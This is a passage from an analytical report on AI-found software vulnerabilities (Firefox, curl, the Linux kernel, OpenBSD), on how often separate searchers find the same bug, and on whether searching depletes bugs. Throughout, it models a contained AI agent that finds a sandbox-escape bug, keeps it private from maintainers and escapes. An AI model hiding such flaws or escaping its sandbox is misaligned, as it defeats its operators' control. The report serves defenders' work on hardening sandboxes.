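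The OpenBSD search also shows that the cost of a single find can be misleading. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It produced several dozen other findings, so the average was a few hundred dollars each. The hour that led to Copy Fail is similarly weak evidence of how long a find usually takes, because people seldom report searches that find nothing.

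The cost of an OpenBSD finding, a few hundred dollars, isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's $1,279 for a Linux flaw because the two teams counted different things. Each of the 948 Linux flaws gave an ordinary user full control of a machine, while the worst of the OpenBSD findings could crash one. OpenAI's cost per unconfirmed candidate, $525, is closer to the OpenBSD figure.

Mythos Preview found a memory error in a commercially used virtual machine monitor, the type of program that QEMU and Firecracker belong to. Its developers wrote it in a memory-safe language, but such programs still need some code that the language cannot check. A malicious guest could have used the flaw to crash the host. Mythos Preview did not manage to build a working exploit, so it did not demonstrate an escape.

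Carlini and colleagues reported thousands more flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the reports by hand, and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. If the other reports were as accurate, they would include more than a thousand critical flaws. The team could describe only a few of the flaws because fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities had been completely fixed at the time.

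Two of their tests held the effort or the flaws roughly constant, which makes the model's own contribution easier to see. In the first, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the team graded the resulting crashes on five levels of severity. The older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many crashes in total, with 595 at the two lowest levels, a few at the next two, and ten at the highest. Crashes at the highest level let an attacker take control of the program, and neither older model caused any.

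The second test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview made far more of the same flaws usable. The rate of finding usable flaws, on which g depends, can therefore grow much faster than the rate of finding flaws overall.

### Firefox and Chrome

Maintainers can judge better than AI companies how many of the discovered vulnerabilities matter, because maintainers have to fix them. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

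Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 April bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally and attributes them in roughly equal parts to Mythos Preview, other AI models and older techniques such as fuzzing. AI models therefore found about 345 bugs, or four in five, not counting any that outsiders found with AI.

Firefox also allows a comparison between models. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's statement that an earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The yield rose twelvefold, to 271, within two releases. Mozilla credits better models, but also its own improvements in directing them, running many at once and filtering their output. After the first search, it built a system that gave each agent a target file and a way to create and run tests. The better model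 therefore accounts for an unknown share of the increase.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It usually bases a high rating on the type of crash, assuming that a determined attacker might find a way to use the flaw, so the rating does not mean that anyone has a working exploit. Most high-severity bugs would also give an attacker control of only a confined part of the browser. The 180 bugs are therefore not equivalent to 180 of OpenAI's Linux flaws.

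The design of the software also affected how many vulnerabilities were found. Mozilla's logs contained many attempts at one kind of escape from the browser's sandbox. All of them failed because the developers had changed the design after human researchers reported several escapes of the same kind.

The figures for Chrome are less informative. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Chrome's developers fixed three of them within days of their introduction. Flaws fixed that quickly may never reach most users. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one Chrome update in late October fixed 52 vulnerabilities, four of them critical, but that total does not separate the vulnerabilities found by AI from the rest.

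### curl

curl is a program for transferring data over networks, and billions of devices contain it. It is much smaller than a browser or a kernel, and people have examined it unusually closely. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes detailed accounts of the reports he receives.

Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, with 35 published CVEs in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. AISLE's engineers worked alongside the tools, so the agents did not find these vulnerabilities unattended.

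Mythos Preview did much less well in curl than in Firefox. It had found a single CVE by May, according to AISLE (2026). On 24 August Stenberg announced that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then ran its own system on the code and had sent 29 reports by the following day. Six of its finds became CVEs. Fort works for AISLE and has an interest in the comparison, but the sequence of events is public. In this case, an empty result from one strong system was a poor guide to what a different system would find days later.

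In November curl's maintainers received an email with a larger batch from OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects. It reported 45 security vulnerabilities, 44 of low severity and one of medium. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' first verdict on each.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
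| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. One report was completely wrong, and the change it proposed would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too readily. The maintainers had recently raised their threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, so they might have accepted more of the same reports a year earlier.

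The curl reports were very different from those on which Carlini and colleagues measured 89% agreement on severity, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Anthropic sends its contractors the most severe findings first, whereas nearly everything in the curl batch was at the bottom of the scale, where it is hardest to tell a bug from a vulnerability. The contractors also judged flaws from many projects, while curl's maintainers know how people use their program.

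### False reports, duplicates and human review

Until early 2026, many AI vulnerability reports described flaws that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk in October, shows one that cited a function missing from curl and a crash that never happened. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February. Mozilla's first trials, with models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, produced too many false alarms to be worth expanding.

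Such inventions have since become rare. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that they have practically disappeared from curl's reports since the spring, even though every one of the hundreds of reports in the preceding months had involved AI. In Mozilla's experience, the main improvement was to let the agent write and run tests, so that it could discard ideas that failed. This works especially well for memory errors, because standard tools detect them reliably. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

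Other kinds of flaw lack such a clear test. An agent may describe a program's behaviour correctly but be wrong to call it a flaw, because the project never promised to protect users in that situation. This may partly explain why OpenAI's models still produced many false positives, as the company warned in June. In OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates and reassess the severity.

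Duplicates inflate the totals in two ways. One search may find the same flaw repeatedly or reach it by different routes. OpenAI's October run had 1,169 exploits for 948 flaws, so counting exploits would have overstated the number of flaws by 23%. Separate searchers may also find the same flaw, and adding up their announcements would count it more than once. In his slides, Stenberg attributes some of curl's duplicates to people running the same tools.

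Human review has the opposite effect, because it keeps published totals below the number of flaws that agents have found. Each curl report takes hours to days of work, according to Stenberg's slides. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) records about ten new reports per day in one week of October, with thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change to the overload on the main maintainers and notes that more than 90% of past submissions had ranked below high severity.

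Firefox had more people available, with over 100 contributing code to its recent security work. Its total of 423 fixes in April still depended on how fast developers could repair flaws as well as how fast agents could find them. An agent trying to exploit a flaw does not have to wait for developers, because it can test the exploit itself and does not need a maintainer to judge the flaw's severity. The public record therefore probably lags behind what a capable agent could find for its own use.

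### What a CVE count measures

CVE counts are an unreliable way to compare projects and years because organisations assign CVE numbers under different rules. The Linux kernel's developers assign one to almost every fix that might affect security, so a month with more bug fixes can raise the kernel's count even if none of them removes an exploitable flaw. Many of the flaws that AI agents recently found may be missing from that count because they have not been fixed yet.

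Mozilla long grouped the bugs that its own staff had found and gave each group one CVE number. In Firefox 150, three numbers covered 316 bugs, and one of them covered 154. Anyone who counted CVEs would have missed most of the largest batch of bugs found by AI in the browser's history.

Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug that it finds internally (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, had 167 CVEs, of which 108 were high in severity, 52 moderate and 7 low (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). That is far more than the three group numbers in Firefox 150, but the newer release fixed fewer bugs than those three groups alone contained. Bug counts per release are also hard to compare over time, because Firefox moved to a faster release schedule in September and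 each version now has less time to accumulate fixes.

Braun and Kerschbaumer add that companies need not assign CVEs to flaws they find internally, and some browser makers do not. A company could therefore use AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws in its own code without changing its CVE count. For the kernel, OpenAI's count of 948 flaws is a better starting point for estimating g than any CVE total, because each of those flaws has a tested exploit and the cost of finding them is public.

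## How often separate searchers find the same bug

The collision rate is the share of vulnerabilities known to one party that another party also finds within a given time, without learning of them from the first party or from a published fix.

A high collision rate both helps and hurts a sandbox's operator. If an agent finds an escape bug and keeps it to itself, the software's maintainers will probably find the bug soon too and fix it. But maintainers need time to write fixes and operators need time to install them, and an agent will probably find some of the known flaws in the meantime.

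The overlap rate is the number of flaws both sides know divided by the number one side knows, so it depends on whose flaws are counted. If an agent knows of 10 flaws, the maintainers know of 1,000, and 8 are on both lists, the maintainers know 80% of the agent's flaws and the agent knows 0.8% of theirs. Even an 80% overlap doesn't make the sandbox secure, because either of the two flaws the maintainers don't know about may be enough for an escape, as may any of the eight shared flaws until the host runs the fix.

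### A private stock of exploits

Most of the older research on collisions informed a debate about whether governments should keep zero-days for their own use or report them. A government that keeps one is betting that no adversary will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and the zero-days they used. The exploits came from a private research group that the study calls BUSBY, some of whose members had worked for nation-states. The data showed when BUSBY found each flaw and when an outsider later found it, if one did.

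More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the data ended in March 2016. Private life expectancy, the average time from a flaw's first private discovery to its public disclosure, was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed private for more than 9.5 years. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so it usually had years to use the exploit. Flaws it bought from outsiders stayed private for only 1.4 years on average.

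To measure collisions, Ablon and Bogart divided the period into windows and calculated how much of the stock outsiders found and disclosed in each.

| Length of window | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
| 365 days | 5.76% (median) |
| 14 years (all the data) | 40% |

They suggest that the yearly rate is low because private groups and people who publish their finds look for different flaws and use different methods. Fuzzing, for example, often finds different flaws than manual searching does. Flaws may also be so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any.

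### Why 14.5% a year is not 5.7%

If the hazard is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies a hazard of 1/6.9, or 14.5% a year. At that hazard, 13.5% of the flaws would become public within a year, because 1 − e^(−0.145) = 0.135. The yearly collision rate is less than half of that 13.5%.

Sampling error probably does not explain the gap. Ablon and Bogart give a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years for life expectancy, which corresponds to hazards between 11% and 19% a year. This must be a range for the average, because at least half of the exploits fall outside it, although Ablon and Bogart describe it as the likely life of any given exploit.

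The main reason is that the two figures count different events. The period when a flaw is private ends once the flaw becomes public for any reason. If BUSBY published a flaw itself, for instance, that period would end without a collision.

The two calculations may also divide by different totals. The survival model used 127 exploits, while the whole collection had 207. If the collision rate was a share of the whole collection, that alone would lower it, since 13.5% of 127 flaws is 8.3% of 207. Flaws that BUSBY found partway through a window would lower the rate further, because outsiders had less time to find them before the window closed.

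The 5.76% figure is a median, so a few years with many collisions barely affect it. The yearly rates had a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, so the rate must have reached about 13% in at least one year. The average was therefore probably higher than the median.

The 14-year figure allows a rough check. If BUSBY acquired its flaws at an even pace over T years, and outsiders found each one at a constant hazard h, the share found by the end would be

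1 − (1 − e^(−hT))/(hT).

With T = 14 and a share of 40%, h comes to about 8% a year, which lies between the two published figures.

Even 14.5% may be too low at first for an escape bug that an agent has just found. If a quarter of flaws become public within 1.5 years, the hazard is about 19% a year, so 17% of new finds would become public within a year and about 5% within 90 days. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) puts the risk of independent discovery in the first 90 days below 1%. (The VEP is the process by which the US government decides which flaws to disclose.) But the 0.87% rate is for the whole stock of flaws in a 90-day window, including those that had already stayed private for years. Ablon and Bogart note that when outsiders did find a flaw, they often found it within the first year.

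Clary also points out that the study measures how often flaws become public, while the policy debate is about how often a secret rival finds them. This matters less here, because an operator mainly needs to know when the maintainers will learn of a flaw.

### Public bug reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured collisions by counting how many flaws had more than one finder in a sample of flaws reported to the makers of four widely used products.

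| Software | Years | Flaws in sample | Duplicates | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2016 | 1,739 | 108 | 6.2% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 473 | 81 | 17.1% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 85 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Total | 2009–2016 | 2,649 | 268 | 10.1% |

They put the overall rate at 10 to 15%, compared with 1 to 6% in previous estimates.

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of products. Chrome supplied two-thirds of the sample, and without it the rate would be 17.6%. The OpenSSL figure is based on two duplicates, so the true rate could be well below 1% or as high as 8%. The sample covers only about half of the 5,233 flaws in the full dataset. If none of the remaining flaws had a second finder, the overall rate would fall to 5.1%.

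These rates are hard to compare with RAND's because they are not yearly. A second person can normally report a flaw as new only until the fix is out, which may take only weeks. If the flaws in the sample stayed open for 90 days on average (an illustrative figure), a 10.1% collision rate would correspond to a hazard of 0.43 a year, or a 35% chance of a second discovery within a year. RAND's median for a 90-day window was 0.87%, so the difference between the studies may be closer to tenfold than twofold.

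Some of that difference comes from the flaws themselves. Chrome, Firefox and Android attract many searchers, who look at the same new code at the same time, often for the same reward. BUSBY chose flaws that it could exploit, and a flaw was worth keeping only if others did not already know about it. Easily found flaws would therefore be common in the public reports and rare in BUSBY's stock.

A contained agent resembles BUSBY in that it needs a flaw it can exploit and would keep that flaw private. But it searches more like the people who send in public reports, because many of them now use the same or similar models. RAND's rate is therefore probably too low for a flaw that a widely available model can find. It may still be about right for a flaw that takes an unusual method or a very large budget to find.

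RAND also measured its rate when people searched less. A yearly rate of 5.76% corresponds to a hazard of 0.059. If outsiders searched ten times as hard with the same methods, the hazard would be 0.59 and the yearly rate 45%. Ablon and Bogart saw a similar change in their data, where outsiders found flaws faster after 2008 than before.

An agent with several escape bugs is much harder to stop than an agent with one. If an agent has three bugs, and each has a 45% chance of becoming known within a year, independently of the others, the maintainers have only a 9% chance of learning about all three in that time.

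### Duplicate reports in Linux

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained that AI reports had made its security mailing list almost unmanageable. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". New kernel documentation says that several researchers regularly find the same bug with AI at once, "often on the same day". The list is private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, so people reporting a bug can't see whether someone else already has.

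In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable versions, also says that different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told The Register, in *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*, that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. If that is a share of reports, the share of flaws with more than one finder could be higher or lower than 30%, depending on how many reports each duplicated flaw received. Out of 100 reports, 30 would repeat an earlier one and 70 would describe distinct flaws. If no flaw had more than two reports, 30 of the 70 flaws, or 43%, had a second finder. If each duplicated flaw had four reports, only ten flaws, or 14%, had more than one finder.

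Even 14% within days or weeks would be far above RAND's rate, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, some duplicates are not cases of two searchers finding the same latent flaw. Torvalds mentions telling people that developers had fixed their bug a week or a month earlier, and those people may have been searching an old copy of the code. Second, the list omits any flaw that a group finds and keeps secret, so duplicate reports are mainly evidence about flaws that are easy to find with current tools.

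The developers disagree about what this means for embargoes, the periods when finders and maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, told colleagues in April that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivial for others to find. If others can find a flaw that easily, an embargo would achieve little. He also suggested not using language models to write patches for flaws under embargo.

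Greg Dahlman, another developer, replied that using a model to work on a secret flaw was unlikely to reveal it to other users, because an embargo lasts at most 14 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model. If he is right, duplicates come mainly from models having similar abilities, and secrecy during the embargo would not prevent them. Dahlman worried that AI had made flaws much easier to find but not correspondingly easier to fix, and shorter embargoes would not change that.

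An embargo can also fail without AI or an independent discovery. Dirty Frag, another 2026 kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user take control of a machine, was due to stay under embargo until 12 May. On 7 May a developer who didn't know about the embargo published a closely related flaw after spotting the problem in a public code change. The finder of Dirty Frag then disclosed it early, before all the patches were ready. This was not a collision under the definition used here, because the developer learned of the problem from the maintainers' own work, though iTnews describes it as parallel discovery. The effect on operators is much the same as in a collision, because the flaw becomes public before they can get the fix.

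### The October run

OpenAI's October search produced a much larger set of flaws to compare with those others knew about. Radar Digital reports the status of the 948 flaws at the end of the ten days of search and analysis.

| Status | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fix already in the kernel | 61 | 6.4% |
| Fix in preparation | 43 | 4.5% |
| Under public discussion | 299 | 31.5% |
| None of these | 545 | 57.5% |

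The first three groups together make up 403 flaws, or about 43%. Some of the activity followed the hundreds of reports and proposed patches that OpenAI had forwarded. Radar Digital says the figures also reflect independent work by Linux developers but doesn't give a split, so the 43% can't be read as a collision rate for the ten days.

The true collision rate is therefore between zero and 43%. If the 61 merged fixes were the only independent discoveries, the rate would be 6.4%, slightly above the median for a whole year in BUSBY's stock. The 299 public discussions are the most uncertain part. Torvalds had argued in May that bugs found by AI are not really secret and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time, so OpenAI's own reports may have started many of these discussions.

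A better estimate would need the date OpenAI found each flaw, the date somebody else first reported it, and whether the second finder had seen OpenAI's report. Developers may also have started work on some of the shared flaws before the run, possibly weeks before OpenAI's agents found them.

The status figures are more useful for the other half of the problem, flaws that defenders know about but have not yet fixed. Only 61 fixes were in the kernel when the ten days ended, although OpenAI's model had proposed patches for all 948 flaws. The title of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, wrongly suggests that the flaws were gone. Another 299 flaws were under public discussion, so an agent with internet access could have read about them.

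A smaller case in October is clearer evidence of an independent find. OpenAI reports that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites. Another company, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaw. Two professional teams can therefore find the same serious flaw at around the same time, but one case is not enough to estimate how often that happens. OpenAI also had more reason to mention a flaw found by two partners than one found by a single team.

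### Do similar models find similar bugs?

Torvalds's complaint suggests that people with the same tools find the same bugs. There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose that a first searcher has a chance pᵢ of finding flaw i, and a second searcher has a chance qᵢ. If their luck is independent, the expected share of the first searcher's finds that the second also makes is approximately

(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …) / (p₁ + p₂ + …).

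The overlap depends on how many flaws each searcher finds and on whether the two are good at finding the same ones. In the following example, the flaws are split into two equally large groups, A and B. The first searcher has a 90% chance of finding each flaw in group A and a 10% chance of finding each flaw in group B. Every searcher in the table finds half of all the flaws on average.

| Second searcher | Chance in group A | Chance in group B | Share of first searcher's finds |
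|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Equally good at both | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite strengths | 10% | 90% | 18% |

Two copies of one model with the same instructions and budget should be close to the first row. BUSBY and the public researchers of its time may have been closer to the last row.

The evidence from 2026 supports this explanation but does not measure the overlap. AISLE found six flaws in curl just after two leading AI systems had found none, which suggests that a tool with different strengths or better support software can find flaws that others miss. The duplicate reports in Linux, however, suggest heavy overlap among people who use the same tools.

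Repeated runs of a single model do not always find the same bugs either. Anthropic's search took a thousand runs to find the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Each run has only a small chance of finding a flaw like that, so two short searches with the same model would usually not both find it, though two very long ones probably would. A larger budget therefore raises the collision rate even when the model stays the same.

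Duplicates within one large search, such as the surplus exploits in OpenAI's October run, do not measure how often independent searches find the same bug, because one system divides the work among its agents.

OpenAI's July and October kernel searches could directly test how often separate searchers find the same bug, but their totals do not show how many of the July flaws were still in the kernel in October, or how many of those the second search found again. The share of remaining flaws found again would be a collision rate between two models from the same company.

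Researchers can also compare human and model finds flaw by flaw by testing a model on flaws that people have already found. In 2025, Heelan used flaws he had found in the kernel's ksmbd file server as a quick benchmark for o3. This kind of benchmark measures how many of the person's finds the model also makes, but not how many of the model's finds the person would have made.

If similar models do find similar bugs, a developer can search the sandbox's software with the agent's model before the agent does, and fix the bugs it finds. In the example above, a first search with the same strengths as the agent would remove 82% of the flaws the agent would otherwise find. A search of the same size with opposite strengths would remove only 18%, so a different tool is a useful addition to the agent's model but a poor replacement for it.

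Even the better result can leave a sandbox insecure. Suppose the software has 20 usable flaws, ten in each group, and the agent would find ten of them on average. After the developer searched and fixed what it found, the agent would still find 1.8 on average and have an 85% chance of finding at least one.

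## Whether searching uses up the supply of bugs

A developer who searches a sandbox's software for bugs and fixes them is relying on the supply being limited, so that enough searching will leave the agent little to find. If the supply isn't limited, the developer can fix hundreds of bugs and hardly change the agent's chances of finding one.

The argument that searching makes software safer has four steps:

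1. A program contains a finite number of bugs.
2. Fixing a bug removes it for good.
3. New code adds fewer bugs than fixing removes.
4. Mature code therefore has fewer bugs each year, and they take longer to find.

Even if the first two steps hold, the third depends on how hard people search. Suppose that developers add a new flaws a year and that each flaw in the code has a hazard h of being found and fixed. If there are N flaws, the number changes each year by

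a − hN,

and it stops changing when N = a/h. With 50 new flaws a year and a hazard of 1/4, the code settles at 200 flaws. Ten times as much searching of the same kind would raise the hazard to 2.5 and bring the number down to 20. It would not go below 20 unless developers searched harder still or wrote better code.

### Sparse and dense bugs

Hardly anyone disputes that the number of bugs is finite. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts this, but argues that "we're nowhere near the saturation point" because each better model exposes bugs that earlier tools could not reach. AISLE sells bug-finding tools, so it has an interest in more bugs remaining.

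The more useful distinction is between sparse and dense bugs. Bugs are sparse if there are so few that fixing one noticeably reduces the chance of finding another, and dense if there are so many that fixing one makes no practical difference. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the stricter mathematical sense, in which case they would never run out, just as there is always another fraction between any two fractions.

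A tester cannot tell from the first few finds which case applies. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) describes a hypothetical system with a million bugs, each so rare that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. A tester would still find one of them after about 1,000 hours. The table compares this system with an invented one that has only ten bugs but yields them at almost the same rate at first.

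| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs at the start | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Average time to hit a particular bug | 10,000 hours | 1,000,000,000 hours |
| Expected finds in the first 1,000 hours | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Bugs fixed after 50,000 hours | 9.9 | 50 |
| Expected finds in the next 1,000 hours | 0.006 | 1.0 |

In the sparse system, 50,000 hours of testing almost certainly remove every bug. In the dense system, the defender fixes five times as many bugs in that time, but the attacker's chances of success stay the same. Even after a million hours, the defender would have fixed only about 1,000 of the million bugs, so there would be a 0.1% chance that they had fixed the one the attacker finds.

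Real software probably contains both easy and hard bugs. A mixture of the two fits the lifetimes of Linux kernel bugs much better than a single hazard rate does, and searching would use up the easy bugs first.

### What fixing removes and new code adds

Searching reduces the supply of bugs only when the finder reports them and the maintainers fix them, which can take a long time. Anderson cites a 1985 study that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. When OpenAI's ten-day kernel run ended in October 2026, only 61 of the 948 flaws it found had a fix in the kernel.

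A fix can also create a bug. One such mistake in the kernel's packet-filtering code lasted for 19 years. And publishing one bug can help people find others like it. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) gives the example of the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. These had been around for some 20 years with little attention from outsiders, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more. In a case like this, each find raises the rate of discovery for a while, even though the supply is falling.

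Some bugs disappear unnoticed because a developer happens to rewrite the code. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, measured how quickly this could happen by following lines of code from one version to the next. In Firefox's C++ files, developers changed about half of the distinct lines over 43 versions. Lohn's fitted curve levels off at 78%, which leaves about a fifth of the lines untouched. For the browser's JavaScript files, it levels off at only 32%. Routine rewriting would never remove a bug in the untouched lines.

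The longest record of how many flaws new code adds comes from OpenBSD, whose developers have long prioritized security. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) traced 140 vulnerabilities through fifteen releases between 1998 and 2005. The code in the first release had 8.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, and code added in later releases had from 0 to 33. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of new code and the number of vulnerabilities in it. The highest figure came from a release that added encryption software, which may have attracted extra scrutiny.

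In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. The density of flaws in new code kept fluctuating in both projects. They conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

The Linux kernel gains far more bugs than either. Qu's collection of kernel fixes averages about 6,000 bugs a year since 2005, counting only those whose fix names the change that caused the bug. Most are not vulnerabilities, but even a small share could be a steady supply. Anderson suggests that software may reach a rough balance, in which each round of new code cancels the reliability gained from fixing bugs since the last round.

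### Evidence from reporting rates

If searching uses up the supply of bugs, people should report fewer flaws over time in code that no longer changes. Ozment and Schechter tested this on the 87 OpenBSD vulnerabilities that were already present in the first release they studied. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The expected rate fell from one every 20 days to one every 42 days. They estimated that people had found 67.6% of the vulnerabilities in the original code by the end, which would leave about 42 still to be found.

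The decline seems to have continued. Of the 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, 114 were discovered after the earlier study ended. That is about 8 a year, compared with 20 a year before. They also report that the density of vulnerabilities fell over time in both OpenBSD and Firefox.

The densities are less convincing than the yearly counts. Shi and colleagues estimated how many flaws a past release contained by counting the ones people found later. A release from just before the end of the study appears almost free of flaws because nobody has had time to find them. If flaws last four years on average, the method would catch 71% of those present five years before the end but only 22% of those present one year before. The measured density would fall by more than two-thirds between those dates even if the true density stayed the same. The researchers warn that they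 probably undercounted flaws in recent releases. This undercounting cannot explain a decline over 22 years, but it affects much of Firefox's nine-year record.

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a public database. He followed the vulnerabilities in one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. When he restricted the data to severe vulnerabilities, depletion was, if anything, slightly slower.

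Rescorla's data could not rule out a constant supply of bugs, but that does not show the supply stayed constant. His samples were small, at 39 to 111 vulnerabilities per system. With 39, even if the rate halved, from 26 in the first half of the period to 13 in the second, the drop would be barely distinguishable from chance. Ozment and Schechter also point out that his database did not reliably record when a flaw first appeared, whereas they checked the old source code by hand. Still, even without correcting for biases that exaggerated depletion, the fastest depletion Rescorla could get from the data was a half-life of about 2.5 years.

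Whether security bugs become more or less common over time may depend on the project. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general rise or fall in security bugs across projects, though some had strong trends up or down.

None of these studies measured how hard people were searching, so a fall in reports could mean that bugs had become scarce or that searchers had lost interest. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention lost interest as a possible explanation for any decline that earlier researchers observed. Interest in OpenSSL grew after Heartbleed, a serious flaw that became public in 2014. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), the project's monthly code changes had tripled by the end of 2016, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's list of known flaws had been short before Heartbleed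 because the project was neglected.

*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people who committed security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This is consistent with effort determining how many flaws got fixed, but a rise in reported flaws could also have drawn in more people.

Firefox's flaws appeared to be thinning out between 2011 and 2020, a period for which Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 vulnerabilities. In April 2026 alone, with AI models searching, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs, about a quarter of that nine-year total. The two counts use different definitions, but the gap is too large for definitions to explain. Most of the flaws were either long-standing or introduced with new code, and earlier searchers had missed them.

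### Two models of diminishing returns

Anderson's model describes how fast software improves when people test it at random and fix each bug as soon as they find it. Suppose that bug i turns up rᵢ times per hour of testing on average. The chance that nobody has hit it after t hours is e^(−rᵢt), so the expected rate of finding another bug is

r₁e^(−r₁t) + r₂e^(−r₂t) + …

Bugs that turn up much more often than once in t hours have almost certainly gone by then, and much rarer ones add little to the sum. The rate depends mainly on bugs that turn up about once in t hours. If there are as many bugs that take 100 to 1,000 hours to hit as bugs that take 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and so on up the scale, the sum comes to about

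K/t,

where K depends on the quality of the original code. The table uses K = 5.

| Testing so far | Rate of finding bugs | Bugs found since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1 per 200 hours | – |
| 10,000 hours | 1 per 2,000 hours | 11.5 |
| 100,000 hours | 1 per 20,000 hours | 11.5 |

Testing a hundred times as long makes the software a hundred times as reliable. But the total number of bugs found grows as K × ln t, so every tenfold increase in testing time finds another 11.5 bugs, without limit. A real program would eventually run out of bugs, but we can't tell from the falling rate of discovery how many there are.

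The OpenBSD data fit this pattern. Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard models of how reliability grows, and only a logarithmic model with the same long-run shape fit acceptably. That model has no fixed total number of flaws, so their estimate that 67.6% of the flaws had been found needs caution.

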